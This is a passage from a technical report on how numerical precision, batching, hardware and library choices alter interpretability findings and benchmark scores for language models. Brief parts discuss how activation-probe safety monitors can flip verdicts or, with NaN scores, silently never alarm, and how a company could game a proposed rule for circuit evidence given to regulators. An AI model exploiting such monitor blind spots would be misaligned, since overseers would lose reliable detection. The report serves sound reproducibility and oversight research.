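Khatri suggests three remedies. Batch-invariant decoding (see "Running a model deterministically") stops batch size from changing the text. The operator can instead pass the finished text through the model again in one fixed configuration and apply the probe to those activations. This makes the probe's result for a given text repeatable, although another run may still produce a different text. The third remedy is to measure the flip rate under the settings the monitor will use.

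The study's design probably makes probes look more stable than they would be in deployment. The spam task is easy, with typical accuracies between 91 and 99 percent. Safety monitors have to keep false alarms rare on harder inputs, and Khatri expects smaller margins and more flips there. No batch held more than 16 inputs, whereas a busy server may batch many more inputs of uneven length and process them with different kernels. Every run used the same software environment, so the results don't cover a new engine or a library upgrade. The item-by-item counts cover only the last layer and probes trained on fp32 activations.

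### Nearest neighbours and top-k features

Some methods classify an input by finding the stored activations closest to it. To test how stable these neighbours are, Khatri listed each input's ten nearest neighbours in two runs and divided the number on both lists by the number on either. At the prompt, this overlap averaged 0.95 in bf16 and 0.99 in fp16, with a minimum of 0.70. An average of 0.95 would result if just over a quarter of the lists had one neighbour replaced. By the 20th generated token, changing the batch size in bf16 had reduced the overlap to between 0.40 and 0.49, depending on the model.

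Nearest-neighbour lists change when two points are almost equally far away, and short lists were less stable than long ones. Measures of overall geometry, such as CKA, can miss these changes. CKA compares the arrangement of all the points at once and equals 1 when two arrangements match. It was at least 0.995 at the prompt in every comparison.

Sparse autoencoders can have a similar weakness. These networks represent an activation using a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The network computes a score for every feature, and a top-k autoencoder then keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero.

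Suppose a sparse autoencoder keeps the *k* highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. If *k* is 2 and three features score 5.100, 3.002 and 3.001, the output is 5.100, 3.002 and 0. If rounding swaps the last two scores, the output becomes 5.100, 0 and 3.002. The two scores moved by only 0.001, but the outputs for those features changed by about 3, and the second feature now appears inactive. An autoencoder that only replaces negative scores with zero would have changed those two features by 0.001 each. The features at risk are those near the cut-off, which are the weakest of the ones kept, so a claim about the strongest feature on a prompt is much safer.

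Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) lost a result to this kind of sensitivity. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training, using a dictionary of 32,768 features with *k* set to 50 and a graph of the 10,000 strongest links between features that were active together. A graph rebuilt on the same type of GPU matched the original bit for bit. On a different GPU architecture, with the same weights, code and libraries, about 150 to 190 of the 10,000 links changed. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed produced graphs that differed by about as much. The team suspects that the bf16 calculation takes a different numerical path on each architecture, which reorders the links near the cut-off.

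Chen and colleagues originally compared a starting graph from one type of GPU with later graphs from others. For DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, they counted how many of four runs changed the graph more than any two of the runs differed from each other. The counts were 0, 2 and 4 after 12, 29 and 60 training steps, so the effect seemed to grow with training. When they built every graph on one GPU architecture, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim that the effect grew. Their main finding still held, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, replacing about 300 links, while two fine-tuned runs differed by fewer than 200.

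Counts of features can also shift. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used an artificial model that represents 22 known features well, so the correct dictionary was known in advance. Bal trained two top-k autoencoders on it, a good one with *k* = 4 and a deliberately poor one with *k* = 13. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary entry pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.90). It counted as inert if that entry never activated on 500 inputs containing the feature.

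With the Linux build of PyTorch 2.13.0, the poor dictionary had 18 recovered features, 3 of them inert. With the Windows build of the same version, it had 19 recovered features, 4 of them inert, although the continuous measurements agreed to four decimal places. The good dictionary had 22 recovered features, 2 of them inert, with both builds. The two builds come from different compilers and contain different mathematics libraries, so they consistently round differently, and no determinism setting can remove this difference.

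Bal attributes the extra feature to a cosine of 0.924, which is near both the 0.90 threshold and the top-k cut-off. But the gap between 0.924 and 0.90 is too large for rounding alone to explain, so the explanation is incomplete unless training enlarged the difference. It may have, since each build trained the model and both dictionaries from scratch. The experiment therefore doesn't show that two builds would disagree about the same finished dictionary, whereas Chen and colleagues' graphs did show disagreement between builds with fixed weights.

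Training settings had a much larger effect than the operating system. In Bal's first runs, which used several processor threads, the poor dictionary recovered 11 percent of the features on average. When Bal switched to one thread and a fixed order of operations, training produced different weights and the dictionary recovered 18 of 22 features. Anyone who retrains a poor dictionary on new software should treat its feature counts as a new result.

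### Formats that cannot hold the activations

A number format can also fail outright. In Khatri's fp16 runs, the activations of Gemma-3-4B exceeded the format's limit of 65,504. The hardware stores such values as infinity, and a later step that divides infinity by infinity produces NaN ("not a number"). Every activation from the middle layer onwards and every logit was NaN, on all datasets and at all batch sizes. Users who had seen the problem before traced it to the way Gemma scales its token vectors, combined with large weights after its normalisation steps. The model ran normally in bf16, which has a much wider range. Khatri excluded the fp16 runs, leaving 768 of the original 864 probes.

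NaN scores can be easy to overlook in a monitor. NaN is never greater than a threshold, so a program that raises an alarm when a score exceeds 0.5 would never raise one if its scores were NaN.

A model can also become much worse at predicting text without producing any invalid numbers. In *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026) tested Pythia-70M, a small open model, on Wikipedia text. Its loss was 4.55 nats in fp32 and 6.68 in bf16. Loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so the geometric mean of that probability fell from about 1 in 95 to about 1 in 800.

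The cause is a large offset shared by all of the model's logits. The median logit is 1,061, while the top two typically differ by only 0.73. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the offset has no effect in exact arithmetic. But bf16 numbers in that range are 8 apart, so logits of 1,061.0 and 1,061.7 both round to 1,064 and the ranking of the tokens is lost. Salishev and colleagues attribute 1.7 of the 2.1 extra nats to the final multiplication that produces the logits and the other 0.4 to attention. When they kept the weights in bf16 but did the arithmetic in fp32, the loss was 4.56.

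A short loss measurement in both formats would have revealed this failure immediately. Measuring relative distance would not have, because rounding 1,061 by at most 4 changes it by less than 0.4 percent. That is smaller than the ordinary bf16 differences in activations that barely affected probes.

### Differences between interpretability libraries

The library that extracts the activations can change them too. nnsight, a common tool, attaches to a model's existing PyTorch code and lets the researcher record or alter values as it runs. The HookedTransformer class in TransformerLens, another widely used library, loads the published weights into its own implementation of each model. By default it also rewrites some of those weights by merging the scaling weights of normalisation steps into the layers that follow and, where the architecture allows, subtracting averages that a later normalisation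 step or the softmax would cancel.

In exact arithmetic, this rewriting changes the model's internal activations but not its output probabilities. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on activations from the original code can therefore fail on activations from HookedTransformer, even without rounding error. HookedTransformer has a loading option that skips the rewriting.

Rounding can add a second difference. Fast attention kernels don't keep the full table of attention weights, so a library that lets researchers inspect that table needs a slower implementation with a different order of operations. The resulting gap can be large in bf16 and almost disappear in fp32, as in Wu and Xu's comparison of two equivalent attention implementations. A researcher checking a library should therefore load the unmodified weights in fp32 in both programs and compare the activations layer by layer. Rounding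 alone should leave relative distances of around one in a million, as in the fp32 runs of Gemma. The first layer with a much larger distance is where the two programs begin to compute different things.

### Checks for each type of finding

Before testing any particular finding, a researcher can rule out the worst failures cheaply. All activations and logits should be finite, the model's loss in the chosen format should be close to its loss in fp32, and both sides of a comparison should come from the same GPU architecture. The remaining checks depend on the method:

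| Finding | How rounding can change it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score near the threshold crosses it, or the generated text changes | Compare verdicts item by item across batch sizes and formats. For generated text, separate items with matching tokens from the rest |
| Nearest-neighbour method | Two neighbours at almost the same distance swap places | Measure the overlap between neighbour lists from two runs, then repeat with longer lists |
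| Top-k feature | A feature near the cut-off drops out and another replaces it | Record how far the feature's score is above the cut-off, and recompute it in fp32 |
| Threshold count | An item near the bar enters or leaves the count | Recount with the bar slightly higher and slightly lower, and report the range |

A researcher can estimate how many items are at risk in a probe or threshold count by running a few hundred inputs at two batch sizes and noting the largest change in score. If that change is 0.04, and 12 of the 10,000 inputs in the full dataset score within 0.04 of the threshold, then about 12 verdicts could flip. This estimate assumes that the small test included changes as large as any in the full dataset. For a top-k feature to be sure of staying in the top k, its activation must exceed that of the nearest excluded feature by more than twice the largest change, as with the two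 leading logits.

A repeated analysis also needs a rule for what counts as agreement. Bal requires result files to match bit for bit on one fixed Linux set-up. On any other machine, numbers must agree to within 0.01 percent, and the poor dictionary's counts to within one. Bal tested the check by changing one count by two and one measurement by 1 percent, and the check rejected both changes. An earlier version of the check had rejected identical results because the files included the running time.

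Results also need to be saved with enough digits. Chen and colleagues had stored similarities to four decimal places, so the smallest difference their files could record was 0.0001. One measure had a standard deviation across reruns of 0.000046, less than half of that. Dividing by this standard deviation put the effect of fine-tuning 30.7 standard deviations from the reruns. They withdrew the figure and now calculate such scores only for measures whose spread is larger than the rounding step.

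## Checking attributions and circuits

Rounding rarely changes a linear probe's classification, but attributions are more sensitive to it. An attribution scores how much an input or internal component contributed to an output. Most methods compute attributions from gradients, which can change completely even when the output barely changes.

### How the scores work

The gradient ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* is the rate at which an output *F* changes as the input *xᵢ* changes. *F* is a single number, such as one token's logit or the gap between two logits. To compute gradients, software runs the forward pass and stores the activations. The backward pass then works from the output towards the input, multiplying the slopes of the layers at those activations.

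The simplest attribution is gradient times input:

*Aᵢ* = *xᵢ* · ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*

If *F* is a weighted sum of its inputs, this gives each input's exact share. If *F* is curved, the score reflects only the slope at *x* itself. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x′*, often all zeros, to the real input:

*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

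In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen points. In exact arithmetic, the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness.

For components inside the model, the usual starting point is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that changes the behaviour, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this takes a separate forward pass for each component, which is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. *The Validation Gap* (2025) gives the formula for copying a clean activation into the corrupted run:

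effect ≈ (*z*clean − *z*corr) · ∂*P*/∂*z*, with the gradient taken at *z*corr

Here *z* is the component's activation and *P* is the output metric. The formula assumes that *P* changes linearly between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) discusses cases where that assumption fails, which can happen even without rounding error.

### Why a gradient can be less stable than its output

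ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For *F* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) with *x*₁ = 1.003 and *x*₂ = 1.000, the output is 0.003 and the gradient is (1, −1), so the two inputs affect the output equally and in opposite directions. In bf16, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 rounds to 1 and the output becomes zero. The gradient becomes (0, 0), because the common libraries set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. The output changed by only 0.003, but gradient times input went from (1.003, −1.000) to (0, 0). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same two results, because in bf16 the two inputs are equal at every point on the path from the baseline.

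In exact arithmetic, the slope assigned to ReLU at zero should almost never matter, because an input of exactly zero is so unlikely. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) tested this by changing the slope from 0 to 1 for 1,000 random settings of a small image classifier's weights. The change altered at least one gradient for every setting in 16-bit arithmetic, for 40 percent of settings in 32-bit, and for none in 64-bit.

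Most current language models use activation functions whose slopes change gradually, unlike ReLU's. But the gradient at an early layer is a product of the slopes of all the later layers, each computed at a slightly wrong activation, so the errors can compound.

### Gemma-4's gradients on long prompts

Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, measured how much gradients can change with numerical precision in Gemma-4, a family of open models from Google. The gradients came from LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Lee computed the first-step gradient for each prompt in bf16 and in fp32, using the same weights, and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal.

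In the upper third of the language model, the cosine was at least 0.96. In the lower layers it depended on the model and the length of the prompt:

| Model | Prompt | Cosine in the lowest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, 200–350 tokens | about 0.7 (median) |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, about 730 tokens | 0.48 (median) |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, about 2,260 tokens | −0.13 (median) |
| Gemma-4-12B | CT scans, 2,400–3,600 tokens | 0.02 (median) |
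| Gemma-4-31B | CT scans, same prompts | −0.41 to 0.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CT scans, same prompts | 0.67 to 0.93 |

Lee could not explain why Qwen3.8-27B was affected so much less. (The two larger models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, the same ones for both number formats.)

A disagreement between bf16 and fp32 does not show that fp32 is right, since fp32 rounds too. Lee therefore tested how much noise the fp32 gradient could tolerate. During the fp32 forward pass, each entry *h* of each layer's output became *h*(1 + σε), where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. Lee then compared the new gradient in the lowest layers with the one computed without noise, on five image prompts:

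| Noise level σ | Runs with a cosine of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 25 of 25 |
| 0.00001 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 of 10 (and 5 were negative) |

The rounding error of fp32, around 0.0000001, was too small to corrupt the gradients, so fp32 is a valid reference here. The bf16 activations differed from the fp32 ones by 0.3 to 1.3 percent, which is 30 to 130 times the noise level of 0.0001 that corrupted seven in ten gradients. On these prompts, the bf16 gradient in the lower layers therefore contains almost no information about the fp32 one. Gradients on long text prompts changed less under noise of 0.0001, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.99, but bf16 still corrupted them.

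The result depends on how the noise is scaled. In an earlier version of the test, Lee scaled it to the typical size of a token's whole activation vector instead of to each entry. This overwhelmed the small entries, and one gradient reversed direction at a σ of only 0.0000001. Someone using that version would have wrongly concluded that fp32 was unreliable too.

Running only the backward pass in fp32 does not help. When Lee did this with activations from a bf16 forward pass, the resulting gradient had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 with the ordinary bf16 gradient. In the ReLU example, both inputs have already been stored as 1.0 by the time the backward pass runs, so it computes the slope at the wrong point even in fp32.

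Even the fp32 gradient poorly predicted the effects of larger changes. Lee moved the lowest layers' LoRA matrices a distance of 0.0001 in the direction that should reduce the loss fastest. On two of the five prompts, the loss fell by at most 18 percent of the predicted amount, and on a third it rose. For the prompt with the largest lower-layer gradient, 54 percent of the squared gradient at layer 11 was on one dark, low-contrast patch near the edge of a scan. A heat map drawn from that gradient would have directed a doctor to this almost empty corner, away from the lesion that the model had to find.

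Lee studied fine-tuning gradients and did not compute any attributions, so applying the results to published attributions requires an inference. That inference is fairly direct for attribution patching, which multiplies activation differences by gradients with respect to the activations. Lee also compared these gradients, and on image prompts their median cosine fell from 0.96 at layer 21 to 0.2 at layer 17. The inference is weaker for most published circuits, which come from smaller models and prompts of a few dozen tokens.

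### Errors from the backward pass

In other models, the error comes from the backward pass itself. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) used the squared gradients of individual texts to predict how much compression would damage a model. On Qwen3-8B, the bf16 and fp32 values agreed for most texts, but in one set of 512, the bf16 value was more than ten times too high for three or four texts and more than 1,000 times too high for one. Using fp32 for the backward pass through the lower half of the model reduced the error in the lowest layers' gradients to 1.7 percent of its previous size, while using fp32 only in the upper half left 96 percent of the error. OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no such failures.

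Attention kernels can also return a wrong gradient after a correct forward pass. Attention compares a token's query vector with a key vector for each token that token can draw on. Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the output, because only the differences between the resulting scores matter. The gradients with respect to those scores must therefore sum to zero. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how rounding breaks this rule. Suppose four keys all have 65,536 as their first coordinate, and the score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. These sum to zero, so the first coordinate of the query's gradient should be zero. But bf16 rounds 1 + 3/1024 to 1, which leaves a sum of −3/1024. The kernel multiplies this by 65,536 and by its scaling factor of 1/8, so the coordinate becomes −24. The inputs and output are exact in bf16, so comparing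 outputs would not reveal the error.

They ran into the problem in practice while training a 450-million-parameter model with FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel. Late in training, they recomputed the backward pass of two attention layers in fp32 while keeping every attention output bit-identical, and the size of the model's gradient fell by a factor of more than 100. Part of the gradient error came from a second flaw, in the output that the kernel saves for its backward pass.

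A researcher can tell the two kinds of failure apart by running an fp32 backward pass on activations from a bf16 forward pass. If the result matches the bf16 gradient, the error came from the forward pass, as in Gemma-4. If it matches a gradient computed entirely in fp32, the error came from the backward pass.

### Direct tests of attributions

No published study seems to have computed the same attributions for a language model in bf16 and fp32, on two types of GPU, or under two versions of a library, and reported how many of the top-ranked items change. The available evidence is fragmentary. *XU-RS* (2026) mentions an attribution for a Llama model that gave infinite or undefined values in fp16 and ordinary ones in bf16, as Gemma-3-4B's activations did. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), an interpretability study of a protein model, later recomputed one of its values on two types of GPU. An Nvidia V100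 reproduced the original exactly, but nobody had recorded which GPU the original run used, so the study could not establish whether hardware explained the match.

The best direct test is in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small network to recognise right bundle branch block, a heart-conduction fault, from electrocardiograms. The paper computed integrated gradients for 443 recordings with two libraries, Captum and Zennit, using the same zero baseline and 50 points on the line from the baseline to the input. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged −0.14, and no single recording's correlation exceeded 0.5. In the plotted example, only Zennit's scores highlighted the M-shaped wave that cardiologists look for. The libraries agreed for four other attribution methods.

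Rounding is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent disagreement, especially since the two programs agreed on the other methods. They were probably computing different things under the same name, although the study does not identify the difference. The experiment shows that "integrated gradients, 50 steps, zero baseline" does not fully specify a method, but it covers only one small network and one task, so it can't show how common such disagreements are.

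Compressing a model can also change its explanations while leaving its accuracy about the same. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) compared the explanations of five image classifiers before and after reducing their weights to 8 bits. One method, LIME, alters an image many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The correlation between the LIME maps before and after compression was 0.987 for DenseNet161 but 0.228 for EfficientNet-B0. Because compression changes the weights, this comparison does not test the effect of rounding during a run. LIME also chooses its alterations at random, so a low correlation needs to be compared with the correlation between two LIME runs on the unchanged model.

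### Circuits in low precision

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out some behaviour. The standard test case is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, tests the connections one at a time by activation patching and removes those whose effect on the output is below a threshold.

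In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran this search with every weight and activation in 8 bits. Its score for separating the connections in the accepted circuit from the rest fell from 0.98 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Patching measures a small difference between two large, nearly equal results, and rounding can easily erase that difference. In their 8-bit format, representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, so adding a connection's contribution of 0.5 to a total of 20 leaves the total at 20, and the connection appears to have no effect.

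Keeping only the attention head under test in fp32, with the other heads in 8 bits and the rest of the model in bf16, raised the score to 0.96. Edge attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut, scored 0.71 on the same task. The shortcut therefore lowered the score more than the mixed-precision setup did on this task, but less than using 8 bits everywhere.

A metric based on logits can have the same problem in bf16. Salishev and colleagues found a large logit offset in Pythia-70M. In that model, a logit difference measured in bf16 would usually be either zero or several times too large, so any circuit search that relied on it would produce rankings based on rounding errors.

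### How much analysts' choices matter

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied a different threat, which would remain even if every calculation were exact. Two competent analysts can study the same model with the same tool and choose different but defensible settings. Mahale listed settings from published work on GPT-2 small and the "Mary and John" task: seven search objectives, seven ways of disabling a component, four ways of corrupting the prompt, four evaluation metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. One objective crashed on every attempt because of an error in the circuit-discovery library. That left 15,840 combinations, or specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit under the threshold rule.

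A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement giving the part of the model where the behaviour mainly sits (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class. If *N* specifications produce statements and *n꜀* of them produce statement *c*, the chance that two randomly chosen specifications disagree is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n꜀*(*n꜀* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

The result was 73.2 percent. The most common statement, which 41.1 percent of specifications produced, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5 percent, placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their combined connections.

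Mahale then fixed one choice at a time to see how far the disagreement fell:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Way of disabling components | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The seeds made almost no difference, but they only selected which prompts the analysis used, so this result does not show that rounding is harmless. Because every specification ran in the same software environment, the 73.2 percent figure does not include any effect of changing the GPU, number format or library version.

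The headline figure also depends on circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1 percent. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2 percent of the time, so the search does better than chance, but not well enough for analysts to agree reliably on where in the model the behaviour sits.

### A proposed rule for accepting circuit evidence

Mahale proposes a test for companies that submit circuit evidence to regulators (see "What to record and what audits should require" for the legal duties). The company lists every defensible specification, runs each one, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The evidence is acceptable at tolerance α if the share of specifications that give the most common statement is at least 1 − α. With a tolerance of 20 percent, at least 80 percent of specifications must agree, so the GPT-2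 evidence, with 41.1 percent agreement, fails.

The rule doesn't require a regulator to decide which settings are correct, but it is easy to game. The company draws up the list of defensible settings, so it can leave out those that lead to conflicting statements. It can also make its statements vaguer, although in Mahale's data even a version with only two possible statements reached just 72.9 percent. The easiest way to game the rule would be to report large circuits. All 2,067 specifications that selected 10,000 connections produced the same statement, which would pass at any tolerance. Random circuits of that size would also pass, because they touch every component of the model and the program always describes them the same way. A sound version of the rule would therefore also require the evidence to beat random circuits of the same size.

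The count excludes specifications that produce no circuit, which here were more than half of the total. The exclusions were so uneven that one of the four metrics supplied 52 percent of the remaining specifications. The rule also measures agreement, not truth, so a bug in a library that everyone uses would not lower the score. The evidence for the rule comes from one model and one task, and Mahale has planned a repeat on Pythia-160M.

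Analysts' choices seem to affect a circuit found on short prompts in a small model much more than ordinary rounding does. Changing the GPU altered fewer than 2 percent of the links in the sparse-autoencoder graphs described in "Checking findings from activations, probes and sparse features", whereas changing the analysis left the median pair of circuits with almost no connections in common. The comparison is rough because the graphs and circuits are different kinds of object, but the difference is large. Rounding can matter more than analysts' choices for gradient-based attributions computed in bf16 on long prompts. If the bf16 gradient is orthogonal to the fp32 one, as in the lower layers of Gemma-4, agreeing on the analysis settings won't correct the result.

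### A three-step check

**The researcher should compute an fp32 reference.** Both the forward and backward passes should run in fp32, on the same weights, for a sample that includes the longest prompts. TF32, a mode in which Nvidia GPUs round fp32 inputs to 11 significant binary digits before multiplying, should be off. Its rounding error of up to 0.0005 is larger than the noise that spoiled most of Lee's image-prompt gradients. For each prompt, the researcher should compare the directions of the two attribution vectors and measure the overlap between their top-ranked items. An average or a small sample can hide the rare failures that Lu and Ni found. If 0.7 percent of prompts fail, a random sample of 20 has an 87 percent chance of containing none of them. Adding the prompts with the largest bf16 gradients makes the sample more likely to include a failure.

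If the two formats give different attributions, the researcher can repeat Lee's test on the fp32 reference, scaling the noise to each entry and using at least two random draws per level. An attribution that changes at a σ of 0.000001 is too fragile even for fp32. One that is stable at that level but changes at 0.0001 is repeatable in fp32, but it needs a caveat if the deployed model runs in bf16, because that model's activations differ from the fp32 ones by far more than the noise. Even a stable gradient can fail to predict the effects of larger changes, so the researcher should also test the top-ranked components with activation patching.

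**A second implementation can reveal errors.** Another library with matching settings, or a short program written directly from the formula, should give the same attribution. If the two disagree, a case with a known answer can show which is wrong. For example, integrated gradients on a weighted sum with a zero baseline must return each weight times its input. *XU-RS* built a model with one deliberately influential token and confirmed that both of its attribution methods ranked that token first. Completeness is another useful check, but it can't detect rounding of the inputs. In the ReLU example, the bf16 scores of (0, 0) correctly add up to the bf16 output of 0.

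Checking that contributions add up to the expected total also catches mistakes in attributions to attention heads. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that code written for other models overstated the heads' contributions about threefold in recent OLMo models. The error arose because these models normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the code skipped that step. A check that only required the heads to account for at least 90 percent of the total would have missed this error, so the check also needs an upper limit.

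For a circuit, the third step should also include a second evaluation metric, since the choice of metric changed Mahale's statements most. If one metric places the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers, the researcher should report both results instead of a single location.

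## Checking benchmark scores against kernels, batch size, precision and caching

A benchmark score averages the verdicts on individual questions. Rounding can change a verdict on a generated answer only if it first changes a token and the new text then leads to a different final answer. The experiments in this section keep the weights, prompts and inference engine fixed and measure how often that happens. (Changing the engine also changes default settings, which "Changing the inference engine or upgrading a library" covers.)

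### Number format, batch size and GPUs

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in the inference engine vLLM. They used all twelve combinations of GPU type (Nvidia's L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32), and repeated each in bf16, fp16 and fp32. The tests were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mostly easier ones) and three levels of the programming test LiveCodeBench. Two of the models write long chains of reasoning and could use up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two had a limit of 2,048.

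This table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve settings, in percentage points:

| Model | AIME bf16 | AIME fp16 | AIME fp32 | MATH500 bf16 | MATH500 fp16 | MATH500 fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
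| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The paper's often-repeated "9% variation in accuracy" comes from the figure of 9.2 (9.15 before rounding). Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.2 points is fewer than three problems. On the six A100 settings, the same model solved 14, 14, 11, 13, 16 and 14 problems in bf16, and 13 every time in fp32.

Answer length varied even more. Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of answer length across the twelve settings for each AIME problem. For the Qwen reasoning model, this standard deviation averaged 9,190 tokens in bf16, 5,990 in fp16 and zero in fp32. If the problems vary independently, the average length over all 30 would still have a standard deviation of about 1,700 tokens in bf16. One bf16 run on AIME would therefore not be enough to show that a new method shortens reasoning by 1,000 tokens.

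Long reasoning is affected most, partly because more tokens give more chances for a flip. In bf16, the Qwen reasoning model's AIME answers first diverged after 46 tokens on average, leaving thousands of later tokens that could differ. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also found near-ties between tokens 1.7 times as often in reasoning models as in ordinary models of the same size. But the AIME columns exaggerate the difference in score spread, because the two ordinary models solve only a few of the 30 problems and their scores have little room to vary. On MATH500 the bf16 spreads are much closer, at 0.8 to 0.9 points for the ordinary models and 1.0 to 1.6 for the reasoning models.

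Even fp32 doesn't keep long answers identical. On the hardest LiveCodeBench level, 24 and 30 percent of the two reasoning models' answers diverged somewhere across the twelve fp32 settings, although accuracy varied by only about half a point. (For MATH500, the paper's main text puts the Qwen reasoning model's fp32 divergence at 2.2 percent and its appendix at 5.8 percent.)

The number format determines the size of each rounding error, while the batch size and the GPUs affect the order of addition. For example, two GPUs can each add up half of a long sum before a final step combines the halves, while with four GPUs the final step combines quarters. To compare these factors, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied before the answers diverged. For the Qwen reasoning model on MATH500, the standard deviation on A100s was 0.39 percentage points in bf16 and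 0.055 in fp16. Using L40S GPUs instead lowered the bf16 figure only to 0.36. Four GPUs usually gave more variation than two on the L40S, but often less on the A100. An evaluator can therefore reduce variation much more by using a more precise format than by choosing a different GPU.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found similar noise on a wider range of hardware. They ran each of ten general-knowledge questions 50 times in bf16, in batches with other questions, on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. The variation was almost the same on all four chips, and in Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. It was large only for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, although the logits varied equally everywhere. The softmax explains why. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

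*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)))

and its slope with respect to the logit gap is *p*(1 − *p*). A shift of 0.1 in the gap therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could estimate a model's instability from one run by looking at how many of its tokens had middling probabilities. They have not tested how well this predicts changes in scores.

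The two papers measured different kinds of variation, which may explain why their batch size results seem to disagree. Fu and colleagues repeated runs on the same GPU and found more variation with larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared GPU types and counts at a given batch size and found slightly less variation with larger batches. Neither result shows that a particular batch size prevents variation.

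Batching can have little effect on a non-reasoning model's score. Pape and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, using greedy decoding in vLLM with batches of four. The scores had a spread of only 0.09 points.

GPU type also affects the benchmark scores of diffusion language models such as LLaDA. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies that differed between GPU types in bf16 but agreed to two decimal places in fp32.

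### From changed text to changed verdicts

Du and colleagues tested the effect of number format alone by running the same models in bf16 and fp16 on the same GPU. Reruns within either format were identical, but TinyLlama-1.1B's text differed between formats on 59 of 100 GSM8K questions. In 30 of those 59 answers, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in bf16 at the point where the texts diverged.

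Across all their models, between 49 and 100 percent of answers changed. The top of that range includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose answers all diverged at the first token. Wu and Xu tested the same model on other prompts, and their counts imply that its first token differed between the two formats on at most 2.4 percent of them, so ordinary rounding probably doesn't explain the 100 percent.

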